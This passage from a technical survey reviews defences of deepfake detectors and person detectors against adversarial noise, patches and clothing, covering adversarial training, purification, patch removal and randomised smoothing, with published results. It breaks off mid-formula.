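$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and L again measures its error on an image x with true label y. The inner part is an attack that searches for the worst change δ within the budget, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part trains the classifier as usual on the resulting images. The classifier's weaknesses shift as its parameters change, so every training step requires a new attack. With ten PGD steps, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

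### Eleven training recipes

Serrano and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that takes less computation on the five deepfake detectors they had attacked. They generated the attacked images once, using undefended copies of the detectors, and made them 20% of the training set. They tried eleven training recipes, which differed in the attacks included (one-step FGSM, PGD, and the frequency-based attack FPBA) and in whether the noise came from one detector design or several. The table shows the average success rate of the three attacks against the undefended detectors and against detectors trained with six of the recipes.

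| Training images | Same design, familiar dataset | Other design, familiar dataset | Same design, new dataset | Other design, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, one design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD, one design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
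| All three attacks, one design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On the familiar dataset, FaceForensics++, every training method helped, and training on a variety of attacks helped most. The defence barely reduced performance on unaltered images, where the average AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.96.

These results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. The test images also came from undefended copies, so even the "same design" columns cover only an attacker who has the old detector and doesn't know it was retrained. The retraining mainly protected the detectors against attacks they had been trained on. After the detectors were trained on PGD images, PGD succeeded less than 1% of the time, but FGSM, a weaker attack, still succeeded 7% to 43% of the time, depending on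 the detector.

The PGD figure is suspiciously good. An average AUC of 0.955 on unaltered images means the detectors misclassified at least 2% of them, yet they misclassified only about 0.1% of the PGD images. The noise apparently made the images easier to classify. Noise that pushes a fake towards "real" differs from noise that pushes a photo towards "fake", so a detector trained on both can learn to infer the label from the noise. If an attacker calculated new noise on the retrained detector, that noise would not reveal the label in the same way.

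### Why fakes from a new source undo the gain

On the new dataset, Celeb-DF, the best recipe lowered the attack success rate against other designs only from 55.8% to 48.9%, and FGSM training raised it to 66.0%. PGD training with several surrogates barely changed the average, although it showed a modest benefit of 14% to 19% on Serrano and colleagues' separate measure, the average relative reduction. They suggest that the detectors overfitted to the noise patterns in their training images.

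Part of the explanation is that detectors trained on one kind of forgery often miss fakes from an unfamiliar source, as *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026) notes. The undefended detectors' AUC was 0.95 on FaceForensics++ but 0.80 on Celeb-DF. The success rates therefore include many images that the detectors would have got wrong without an attack.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, offer a useful way to separate the two problems. A fake stays flagged under attack only if

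$$f(x)-\tau \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[f(x)-f(x+\delta)\big].$$

The left side is the margin, which is how far the fake's score lies above the threshold, and the right side is the attack's reach, which is how far the attacker can lower that score. If a fake from a familiar generator has a margin of 0.4, adversarial training that cuts the reach from 0.9 to 0.3 keeps it flagged. A fake from a new generator may have a margin of only 0.1, so the attack would still succeed even if training cut its reach to 0.3 there too.

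Their experiments show this. They trained a single layer on top of an image encoder that was already resistant to attack, and tested the detector at a 5% false-alarm rate on each dataset. On a general video benchmark, it flagged 72% of fakes before an attack and 63% after changes of two brightness levels. On CivicBench, a new collection of clips showing invented politicians, it flagged 18% before the attack and 13% after. Most of the loss on CivicBench came from margins that were already too small before the attack.

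### When adversarial training works

Full adversarial training, which uses a new attack at every step, can fail even on familiar data. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied three versions of it to four detectors on two datasets. In 22 of the 24 cases, accuracy on unaltered images ended below 70%, and in most it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the other two cases, the detector stayed accurate on unaltered images, but PGD at 8/255 still fooled it almost every time. The same training did not collapse on the task of telling dogs from cats.

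The likely reason is that forensic traces are so much fainter than the features that distinguish animals. A classifier that must ignore every change of up to 8/255 also has to ignore much of the forensic evidence. *Fragile Reconstruction* supports this explanation with a measurement of how much an attack alters the features φ that a detector uses:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

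For DIRE, which uses the difference between an image and its reconstruction, ρ averaged about 0.9, meaning the attack's change to the evidence was nearly as large as the evidence itself. After adversarial training, DIRE classified at most 3.4% of attacked images correctly. LaRE², which measures reconstruction error in a compressed representation, had a lower ρ and did better. It classified 90% of attacked images correctly in the test with the generator Flux, but only 23% to 39% in tests with three other generators.

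An alternative is to start with an encoder already trained to resist attacks on everyday images. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) replaced one detector's CLIP encoder with a version trained this way and retrained only the final layer. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.84 on unaltered images but rose from almost zero to 0.72 under their strongest transfer attack.

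That attack was not built for the new encoder. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the same kind of detector with PGD at 8/255, its accuracy fell from about 80% to between 3% and 11%. Cakiroglu and colleagues found more resistance to smaller changes. With full knowledge of the detector and changes of at most two brightness levels, they reduced the share of political fakes it flagged from 39% to 29%, though a better attack might reduce that share further.

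Their own detector, Tau-Anchor, combines a resistant encoder with adversarial training on the forensic task. During training, the program attacks both real and generated clips at every step and adjusts the last four blocks of the encoder. It also adds a penalty for attacked fakes whose margin m is too small:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\gamma\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(\kappa-m)/\kappa}\big).$$

Here κ is the desired margin and γ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary training has the strongest effect on fakes that the classifier gets badly wrong. This term also raises the scores of fakes just above the threshold, which an attacker can hide most easily.

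Tau-Anchor flagged 78% of the political fakes before an attack, 67% when a fully informed attacker could change each value by two levels, and 58.5% at four levels. Undefended detectors flagged at most 4.5% after a change of one level. The result is credible because a stronger gradient attack and a query attack together defeated only one of 196 clips that PGD had not. Most of the improvement comes from the encoder and the adversarial training. With the standard formula instead of the team's own, the detector still flagged 55% of fakes at four levels, compared with 59% for Tau-Anchor on the same subset.

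An attacker can also try to get real footage flagged as fake. Changing pixel values by up to 2/255 raised Tau-Anchor's false alarms from 8% to 14% of the real clips tested, and changes of up to 4/255 raised them to 22%. Most tests of image detectors allow larger changes, of 8/255 and 16/255.

### Cleaning the image removes the evidence

Another approach is to remove the attacker's noise from the image before classifying it, without changing the classifier. One way to do this is diffusion purification, which forgers use to regenerate a picture's texture. This can work for a classifier that recognises animals, because the animal is still visible afterwards.

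The traces that reveal a fake are often as fine as the attacker's noise, so a filter that weakens one tends to weaken the other. Suppose a generator's traces put a fake 0.4 above the detection threshold, and the attacker's noise lowers the score by 0.6, leaving it 0.2 below. A filter that halves both effects raises the score to only 0.1 below the threshold, so the fake still passes. The filter also halves the margin of every unattacked fake. Filtering helps only if it removes a larger share of the noise than of the traces, and a general-purpose filter cannot distinguish the two.

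Purification greatly reduces detectors' accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, it reduced the accuracy of three detectors to 63%, 51% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues saw a drop from 99.9% to 53.4% for the detector design that Carlini and Farid attacked. Even against attacks that were not designed to survive purification, the defence raised the same detector's accuracy on attacked images only from nearly 0% to about 54%, little better than chance.

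Purification can also hide ordinary editing. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) shows a doctored photo that a forensic method detected before purification but not after. A platform that purified every upload would therefore help forgers hide their edits. It would also replace the fine texture of genuine photos with diffusion model output, so retraining the classifier on purified images would not easily solve the problem.

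### Random changes and tests for tampering

A defender can instead blur, crop or resize each image by a random amount, so that the attacker can't predict exactly what the classifier will receive. Attackers can respond with expectation over transformation. (Randomised smoothing, which combines the verdicts on many noisy copies, can offer guarantees that a single random change can't.)

Mavali and colleagues' results suggest that random changes are a weak defence on their own. They attacked each of four open detectors with noise prepared on the other three, then shrank the images to 75% of their size and compressed them heavily. After this processing, the detectors' average AUC was 0.80 on unattacked images. Noise prepared without random changes lowered it to 0.16, and noise prepared with random resizing lowered it to 0.015. Much harsher processing raised the AUC on attacked images to 0.28 but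 lowered it on unattacked images to 0.67. The processing was fixed, not random, but the attacker had not planned for these exact settings.

Random changes may be more useful for detecting an attack than for removing it. Zhang and colleagues' defence, TRIM, first checks how confident the classifier is. For an image that the classifier considers fake with probability p, the uncertainty is the entropy

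$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Gradient attacks often make the classifier unusually confident, while query attacks tend to stop close to the threshold, where the classifier is unusually uncertain. If the classifier's uncertainty, H, is outside the normal range, TRIM treats the image as an attack and reverses the verdict. Otherwise, TRIM randomly blurs, crops and flips the image, and reverses the verdict if the classifier's output changes too much.

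TRIM averaged 92% accuracy on attacked images from one dataset and 84% on those from the other, across four detectors and six attacks. The team also designed two attacks that keep the entropy normal. Against these, the entropy check alone was right 14% to 37% of the time, depending on the detector and dataset, while both checks together were right 58% to 91% of the time.

This was only a partial adaptive test, because neither attack took the random blurring and cropping into account or tried to keep the output stable when the image changed. Reversing the verdict creates another weakness. An attacker could make the classifier extremely confident that a fake is fake, and the entropy check would then change the correct verdict to "real". Neither adaptive attack tries this, so the reported accuracy doesn't measure how well TRIM would resist it.

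### Splitting the frequencies between several models

Combining the votes of several classifiers helps little if they all rely on the same fragile cues. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) prevent this by giving each classifier different frequency components of the image. They found that a simple classifier could still recognise fakes from about 6% of the components, because a generator leaves traces across the whole spectrum. D4 ranks the frequencies by how useful they are to an attacker and assigns them in turn to four networks, which also go through adversarial training.

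If fooling the system means fooling all n networks, the number of independent directions in which an attacker can do so is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\|g\|_2^2}{n\,\gamma^2}.$$

Here g is the gradient of one network's error, γ is the increase in error needed for a wrong answer, and ε limits the 2-norm of the change. Four networks leave an attacker about a quarter as many usable directions as one network does, so an attacker who has to search by trial and error should need longer to find a direction that works.

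Hooda and colleagues tested this with six query attacks, using 100 images per detector and up to 50,000 queries per image. The best attack succeeded on 28% of images against D4 and 93% against a single adversarially trained network that used all the frequencies. Two earlier ensembles that lacked adversarial training failed on every image under at least one attack. Splitting the frequencies lowered average precision on unattacked fakes from 98% to 93%. D4's average precision was only 59% to 79% on fakes from five generators it had not seen in training.

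Query attacks respond to whatever the target does, so this is a meaningful test against an attacker without the model's parameters. The team left white-box attacks to future work, and there the split may help much less. An attacker with gradients can calculate a change for each network separately and add them together, because changes to different frequencies don't interfere. If each network alone requires a change with a 2-norm of r, fooling all four takes

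$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2+r^2+r^2}=2r .$$

The attacker would need a change only twice as large, and less if fooling a majority is enough.

### Keeping the model secret

Keeping a detector secret doesn't reduce its accuracy and denies attackers its gradients, but noise prepared on open detectors can still fool it, as the RAID tests showed. Mavali and colleagues tested this protection by attacking the commercial detector HIVE with noise prepared on four open detectors. On 200 images, HIVE's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.77 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The same method brought each open detector's AUC close to zero, even though the noise was prepared without that detector. HIVE's secrecy may have helped, but HIVE was also the better detector before the attack.

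Although HIVE still had an AUC of 0.77 under attack, its detection rate at a usable threshold, one with a 5% false positive rate, fell from 99% to 30%. More noise did not always help the attacker. On one of the two datasets, at the threshold HIVE recommends, it caught 72% of fakes with noise of 4/255 but 82% with noise of 8/255, perhaps because the stronger noise looked artificial.

Keeping a detector secret protects it least when the attacker can guess how it works. Demchenko and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between reconstruction-based detectors to the principle these detectors share. *Fragile Reconstruction* found that the attacks transferred even when the attacker knew neither the detection method nor which generator's images the target detector was trained on. Accuracy fell to about 50% because the detectors put almost every image in the same class. Depending on the class,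 a platform using such a detector would either pass almost all fakes or flag almost all genuine photos.

Secrecy protects a detector better when attackers' queries are limited. Mavali and colleagues used 500 queries per image and lowered the average AUC of the four open detectors only from 0.875 to 0.74. Hooda and colleagues' best attack used 20,000, and its success rate was typically above 80% against the detectors they compared with D4. They estimated that 50,000 queries to a commercial service would cost $50 to $75, so a charge per query alone won't deter a forger who needs one important picture.

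Some detectors seem secure even against an attacker who has the whole system, because gradients can't pass through one of their components. Video compression software is one such component. It gives each block of a frame a motion vector, which points to the most similar block in an earlier frame. Some detectors look for unnatural patterns in these vectors. Changing both frames by at most ε alters the difference between any two blocks by at most 2ε, so the best match can't change if it beats the runner-up by more than 4ε. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that only 5% to 11% of blocks meet this condition when ε is one brightness level. They attacked two of these detectors, both already poor, by using the actual compression software to search for effective changes. The share of political fakes flagged fell from 11% to 2% for one detector and from 9% to 4.5% for the other.

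Other defences depend on the attacker not knowing which evidence they use. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, argue that attacks mainly alter simple statistics, such as the average and spread of an image's frequency values, and leave more complex ones alone. They therefore add measures such as kurtosis, which shows how often extreme values occur:

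$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Here c is a frequency value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. This and two other changes raised the accuracy of the detector D³ from 81.9% to 97.2% on existing attack images made by generators adjusted to fool surrogate detectors. The team left out attacks that add noise, because noise may visibly degrade the picture.

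They also avoid adversarial training, partly because an attacker can train a surrogate in the same way and prepare new attacks on it. Their own defence has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows about the kurtosis measure can account for it when calculating the attack. Cakiroglu and colleagues adapted the defence to video and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. On a general benchmark, it flagged every fake before the attack and none after the attack made changes of two brightness levels.

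## Can person detectors be defended against patches and clothing?

Cleaning an image rarely helps a forensic classifier, because a filter that removes the attacker's noise also removes the traces of forgery. Person detectors are easier to defend this way. If someone holds a 40 cm square of printed card, software can blank out the card and they will still be recognisable as a person from their head, arms and legs. Clothing is harder to defend against, because blanking out a shirt and trousers removes most of the person.

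### Finding the patch and removing it

To remove a patch, a defence needs some property that distinguishes it from the rest of the scene. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) assumes that brightness changes more sharply inside a patch than around it. It measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and damps the areas where they differ most.

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use entropy instead:

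$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v .$$

Here p_v is the share of pixels in a small window with brightness v. A plain wall scores close to 0, and a window in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common scores 8. In the team's samples, the average entropy of adversarial patches was at least 30% higher than that of natural images. Jedi flags windows with unusually high entropy, uses an autoencoder to extend the flagged areas to a patch's probable shape, and fills that shape with colours from its surroundings. It located 87% to 93% of patches in three tests, but only 39% of patches designed to look natural.

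*PAD* (2024) points out that an entropy threshold requires prior knowledge of both clean images and patches. PAD instead assumes that a patch and its surroundings carry no information about each other. For example, part of a brick wall helps to predict the rest of the wall, but doesn't help to predict a patch stuck on it. The method takes about 30 seconds per image. In a physical test by Zheng and colleagues, it often mistook people for patches, perhaps because a person also has little in common with the background.

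Other defences train a second network to recognise patches. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *PatchZero*, state the assumption behind theirs, which is that patches tend to be highly textured and to look different from natural images. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete* (SAC), add an assumption about shape. Their network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and the software compares this mask S with every possible square Q of side s. It blanks out the whole square if the two differ in few enough pixels:

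$$d(S, Q) \le \gamma\, s^2 .$$

d is the number of differing pixels and γ is the tolerated share. This covers the whole patch if the patch is a square of a listed size and the mask is accurate enough. The listed sizes for everyday photographs range from 25 to 125 pixels. SAC also removes any other pixels the network marked, which gives some protection against patches of other shapes.

On unaltered photographs, SAC left the detector's AP over all object classes at 49.0%. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels lowered it to 14.4% without a defence and 45.0% with SAC. When Liu and colleagues designed the attack to fool SAC as well, AP was still 44.0%. In the same test, AP with LGS fell from 35.2% to 15.9% when the attacker took the smoothing into account.

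Zheng and colleagues, however, found that their own adaptive attack easily bypassed SAC. A defence that survives its developers' adaptive attacks may still fail against a stronger one.

Removing patches works well when attackers don't adapt to the defence. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the three best defences raised the average AP for people from 30.7% to about 76%. They were PAD; NAPGuard, which trains a detector to find patches; and NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images. Natural-looking patches often escaped detection but were weaker attacks.

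How well a trained patch finder works depends heavily on its training examples. Against the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, the original SAC left AP at 4%. When Zheng and colleagues retrained it on more varied examples that did not include this pattern, AP rose to 71%. They also found that defences located larger patches more easily but protected the detector less well against them. Part of the reason may be that a larger patch hides more of the person, and removing the patch does not restore that part.

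### Limiting a patch's influence

A defence can also leave the picture alone and limit what the patch does inside the network. Xiang and colleagues had found that patches produce extremely large values in a network's features. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, turned this into a defence. At each position, the network describes the image with a list of numbers f, whose overall size is its norm ‖f‖. Their method, feature norm clipping, shrinks any list that is too large:

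$$g = f \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha\, m}{\|f\|}\right).$$

Here m is the average norm over all positions, and α sets how far a norm may rise above that average. The mathematical justification assumes that the patch is far smaller than the image, so its influence is concentrated in a few places.

Clipping can weaken a small patch but leave a larger pattern intact. Suppose a layer has 100 positions, ordinary positions have a norm of 1, and α is 2. A patch that affects 5 positions needs a norm of 20 at each to outweigh the other 95. The average norm is then 1.95, so clipping limits each norm to 3.9 and reduces the patch's total from 100 to 19.5. A pattern that affects 40 positions needs a norm of only 3 at each to reach a total of 120, twice that of the other 60. The average is then 1.8 and the limit is 3.6, so the pattern is not clipped.

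APE, a related defence, first uses unusual features to locate the suspicious region, then clips features only there.

A universal defensive frame adds a border of optimised colours around the picture. It can affect the detection of people it doesn't touch, probably for the same reason that Saha and colleagues' patch in the corner could. A similar method blends a faint optimised pattern into the whole picture. Developers optimise the frame or pattern against an attacking patch, so it works only if later attacks resemble the ones used in training. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the frame lowered AP on unaltered pedestrian photographs from 96.2% to 69.1%. Against a patch designed with knowledge of the frame, AP was 19.3%, worse than the 37.3% of a detector with no defence.

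### From a larger patch to a whole outfit

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feature clipping works only against small patches. They attacked a Faster R-CNN detector with the kind of patch that Thys and colleagues introduced. The usual patch is a square with sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. At that size, the detector with clipping kept an AP above 53% against every patch, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector.

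As the patch grew, clipping kept AP above 60% against patches made for the undefended detector, but AP fell quickly against patches made for the clipped detector. At 1.5 times the usual width, clipping no longer gave any significant benefit against the latter, a failure that would not have shown up in tests using only patches made for the undefended detector.

For someone 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide, the usual patch is 36 cm across and the larger one is 55 cm, wider than the person. Few intruders would carry a patch that large, but clothing can cover as much of the body without looking odd. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimised textures for a shirt and trousers on a simulated body and tested them against nine defences, including all four types of mechanism. They did not try to disguise the textures as camouflage.

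In simulation, seven of the nine defences failed against a texture made for the undefended detector, with AP at or below 5.3%. Feature clipping did little better, at 7.6%. Adversarial training kept AP at 62.7%, but a texture optimised against the adversarially trained detector reduced it to 6.0%. Results on FCOS, a second detector, were similar.

SAC also made detection worse when the clothing was harmless. When the simulated person wore a random texture, AP was 88.5% without a defence and 48.5% with SAC, probably because SAC wrongly identified the clothing as a patch and blanked out much of the person.

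The team then printed four outfits. One was optimised against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against the adversarially trained version, one against the version with feature clipping, and the fourth against all three together. Two people wore each outfit while turning 4 metres from a camera. An attack succeeded if no box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the person sufficiently. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded.

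| Defence | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for adversarially trained detector | Outfit for clipped detector | Outfit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| Entropy and gradients (IDBD) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Defensive frame | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
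| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Feature clipping | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

The last outfit succeeded in about 96% of images against the undefended detector and in at least 64.84% against every defended one. It was optimised against only two of the nine defences, so its success against the other seven came from transfer. The figures for SAC and NAPGuard are identical to those for the undefended detector in every column, so these two defences evidently changed none of the outcomes, probably because they did not recognise the clothing as a patch.

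The row for adversarial training shows why adaptive tests matter. This defence held the success rate to 5.47% against clothes made for the undefended detector, but the rate was 76.56% against clothes made for the trained detector. Testing only the first set of clothes would have made the defence look almost completely effective. The 5.47% figure also serves as a control, because it shows that the trained detector rarely missed these two people when the pattern didn't work on it.

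Hiding the choice of defence gives an operator some protection against single-target outfits. The one made for the trained detector succeeded only 47% of the time against clipping. But the combined outfit removed most of the guesswork for attackers, and its success against the trained detector fell only modestly, from 77% to 65%.

Two wearers are a small sample, and both were between 178 and 188 cm tall, so the results may not hold for people of other builds. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so each outfit was probably tested on 128 frames. The difference between 5.47% and 76.56% would then be 7 frames against 98, which is too large to be chance even though neighbouring frames are similar. The difference between 81% and 83% would be only two frames, which could easily be chance.

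Success also differed greatly between angles, which the averages don't show. From the front, the combined outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Most defences worked best from the side. Averaged over all angles, the outfit's success rate fell with distance against every defence except adversarial training and Jedi, but it stayed above 20% at every distance tested. The adversarially trained detector is worse at finding small figures, which probably explains why distance didn't help it.

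Simulation did not reliably predict which defences would work on real clothes. Against the outfit designed to fool the undefended detector, the detector with LGS had an AP of 0.9% in simulation but found the wearer in 72% of filmed frames. Jedi had the highest AP against the combined texture in simulation but ranked fifth of nine on film. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's better simulated result to unrealistic rendering.

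Jedi's poor results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, who tested patches and left clothing to future work. They rate Jedi as relatively resistant to adaptive attacks because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the patch. Li and colleagues tested both patches and clothing with attacks adapted to the defence, and Jedi's AP was 64.4% against a patch but only 2.3% and 0.7% against two clothing textures. Clothing covers a larger area than a patch, so an attacker can probably accept a weaker effect per square centimetre.

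### Training on patches and noise together

The adversarial training in these tests used faint noise over the whole image, with changes of at most 4/255. It was not designed for patches or clothing, so its success against ready-made outfits is surprising. Training directly on physical attacks seems the obvious improvement, but it takes a lot of computation because the best patch changes as the model learns, as Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) point out in *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches*. Object detection requires even more computation because one photograph may contain many people, and earlier methods search for the best patch position for each.

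PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids that search. It places a square at random within a person's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector's error most. The full change to the training image is

$$\delta = \text{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M) + \delta_g .$$

Here δₚ is a strong pattern of up to 64/255, M is a mask that keeps it inside the selected squares, and Apply places it on the person. The second term, δ_g, is faint noise of up to 4/255 over the whole image. Without random placement, a detector could learn to infer a person's position from the patch, much as a deepfake detector can learn to infer a label from the attacker's noise.

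The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP under attacks made with full access to the detector and its defence. The patch is from Thys and colleagues, and the clothing attacks are AdvTexture and the camouflage pattern AdvCaT.

| Defence | Unaltered photos | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
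| Feature clipping | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Training on noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Against AdvTexture, PBCAT roughly doubled the average precision (AP) achieved by training on noise alone, and it lowered AP on unaltered photographs by less than one percentage point. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for noise alone.

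Neither part of the training pattern would have been enough on its own. Training only on square patches gave an AP of 1.6% against AdvTexture. Adding the faint noise raised it to 24.9%, and selecting the squares by gradient raised it to 63.3% (the main results give 60.2% for the same attack). In a version with 16 squares, doubling the patch's width cut AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong pattern destroys too much of the person for the detector to learn from.

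The method is sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the small squares instead of 50% lowered AP against AdvTexture from 60.2% to 19.0%. These comparisons used the same attacks as the main results, so the main results may be somewhat optimistic for a new kind of garment. Protection also varied by detector. With the defence, AP was only 26.0% for FCOS against AdvCaT and 16.8% for the transformer DN-DETR against AdvTexture, although both figures were close to zero without it.

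PBCAT starts from a network already adversarially trained on everyday images. No such network was available for the YOLO detectors, so Li and colleagues left them out.

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT against adaptive attacks only digitally. They also ran the detector on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. It found the wearers in most frames, but those clothes were not designed to defeat PBCAT. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing and filming weaken an attack. Zhang and colleagues' tests on filmed outfits support this for adversarial training, which did better on film than in simulation. However, the ranking of the other defences changed between simulation and film, which is a reason to be less confident about comparisons between methods.

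### Blurring the strongest patterns

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine adversarial training with a new way of finding suspicious regions. They noticed that adversarial patterns contain stronger contrasts than ordinary scenes at several levels of detail. Their method, ASD, converts the picture to greyscale and measures these contrasts with a wavelet transform. For a block of four pixels with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the strength of the detail is

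$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2 + (c+d-a-b)^2 + (a+d-b-c)^2}.$$

The three terms measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrast. ASD then merges each block into a single value and repeats the calculation on the smaller picture to find coarser patterns. It averages D over neighbouring blocks and blurs the regions where the average exceeds a threshold. At the finest level the threshold is 0.17, so vertical stripes count as suspicious if their brightness differs by more than 17% of the full range.

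A distant person's outfit shows up as finer detail than a nearby person's, and a search for coarse patterns might blur a small figure entirely. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the picture, one unblurred and three blurred using searches of different depths, and merges the results.

An attacker can avoid the blur by using weak contrasts, which ASD relies on adversarial training to handle. The team's proof doesn't establish that these two defences cover every pattern. It shows that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the detail at level i changes by at most 2ⁱε. It doesn't show the reverse, that a pattern with little detail must be a small change to the pixels, and the reverse is false. Repainting a black shirt plain white changes every pixel on it by a large amount but adds almost no detail within it. ASD also works in greyscale, so it can't detect a pattern of different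 colours with the same brightness. Smooth or equally bright patterns might therefore get past ASD.

The experiments are better evidence. The team tried three adaptive attacks: one that followed the gradient through the whole system, one that also penalised strong detail, and one that limited the pattern's brightness range to 0.17. Against patches, the third attack cut the AP of ASD without adversarial training to 58.8%. With adversarial training, the second attack did the most damage, but AP was still 88.0%. An optimiser that penalises greyscale detail can still use smooth patterns or patterns of uniform brightness, so the result suggests that such patterns do not easily defeat the defence, at least on a patch.

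With noise training, ASD's AP was 70.1% against AdvTexture and 54.6% against AdvCaT. The papers on PBCAT and ASD share several authors and report nearly the same figures for noise training alone, so their results can be roughly compared. ASD scored about ten percentage points higher than PBCAT against the patch and AdvTexture, and about the same against AdvCaT. The two methods should be compatible, since ASD alters the picture and PBCAT alters the detector, but neither paper tests them together.

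ASD needs no retraining and left AP on unaltered pedestrian photographs at 96.1%. On the more varied COCO photographs, a stricter measure of accuracy fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. Running the detector four times raised processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. A version that runs it once took 23.3 milliseconds and had an AP of 78.9% against patches.

The benefit was smaller for YOLOv8. The team had to rebuild this detector around a different network because the original lost too much accuracy in adversarial training, and even the rebuilt version had an AP of only 66% on unaltered pedestrian photographs. ASD raised its average AP over four physical attacks from 47.7% to 57.8%, but the much older LGS achieved 53.1% on the same detector and did better than ASD against AdvCaT. An operator whose cameras run YOLO may therefore have to accept a large loss of ordinary accuracy or change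 detectors to gain robustness.

ASD with adversarial training had an AP of 100% in a test on 192 frames of people wearing real AdvTexture clothes and 192 of people wearing real AdvCaT clothes. Adversarial training alone had already reached 99% and 100%, so the test could show almost no benefit from ASD. The clothes were made for an undefended Faster R-CNN, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues had shown that success against such clothes doesn't carry over to clothes made for the trained detector. Neither the PBCAT team nor the ASD team printed an outfit designed to beat its own defence.

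## What can be guaranteed, and what can no detector do?

Tests of a defence show only that it withstood the attacks someone tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. But if fakes resemble real photographs closely enough, it is mathematically impossible for any detector to tell them apart reliably.

### A guarantee made from noise

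Randomised smoothing can turn any image classifier into a certified one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the majority verdict. Suppose the classifier labels a share p of a fake's noisy copies "fake", where p is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that an attacker can't change the majority verdict with any change whose 2-norm is below

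$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and colour values from 0 to 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.32.

The proof works because an attack only moves the centre of the noise. The noisy copies of the attacked image fall largely in the same region as those of the original, so most of them must get the same label. In the worst case, the share that the classifier still labels "fake" is

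$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

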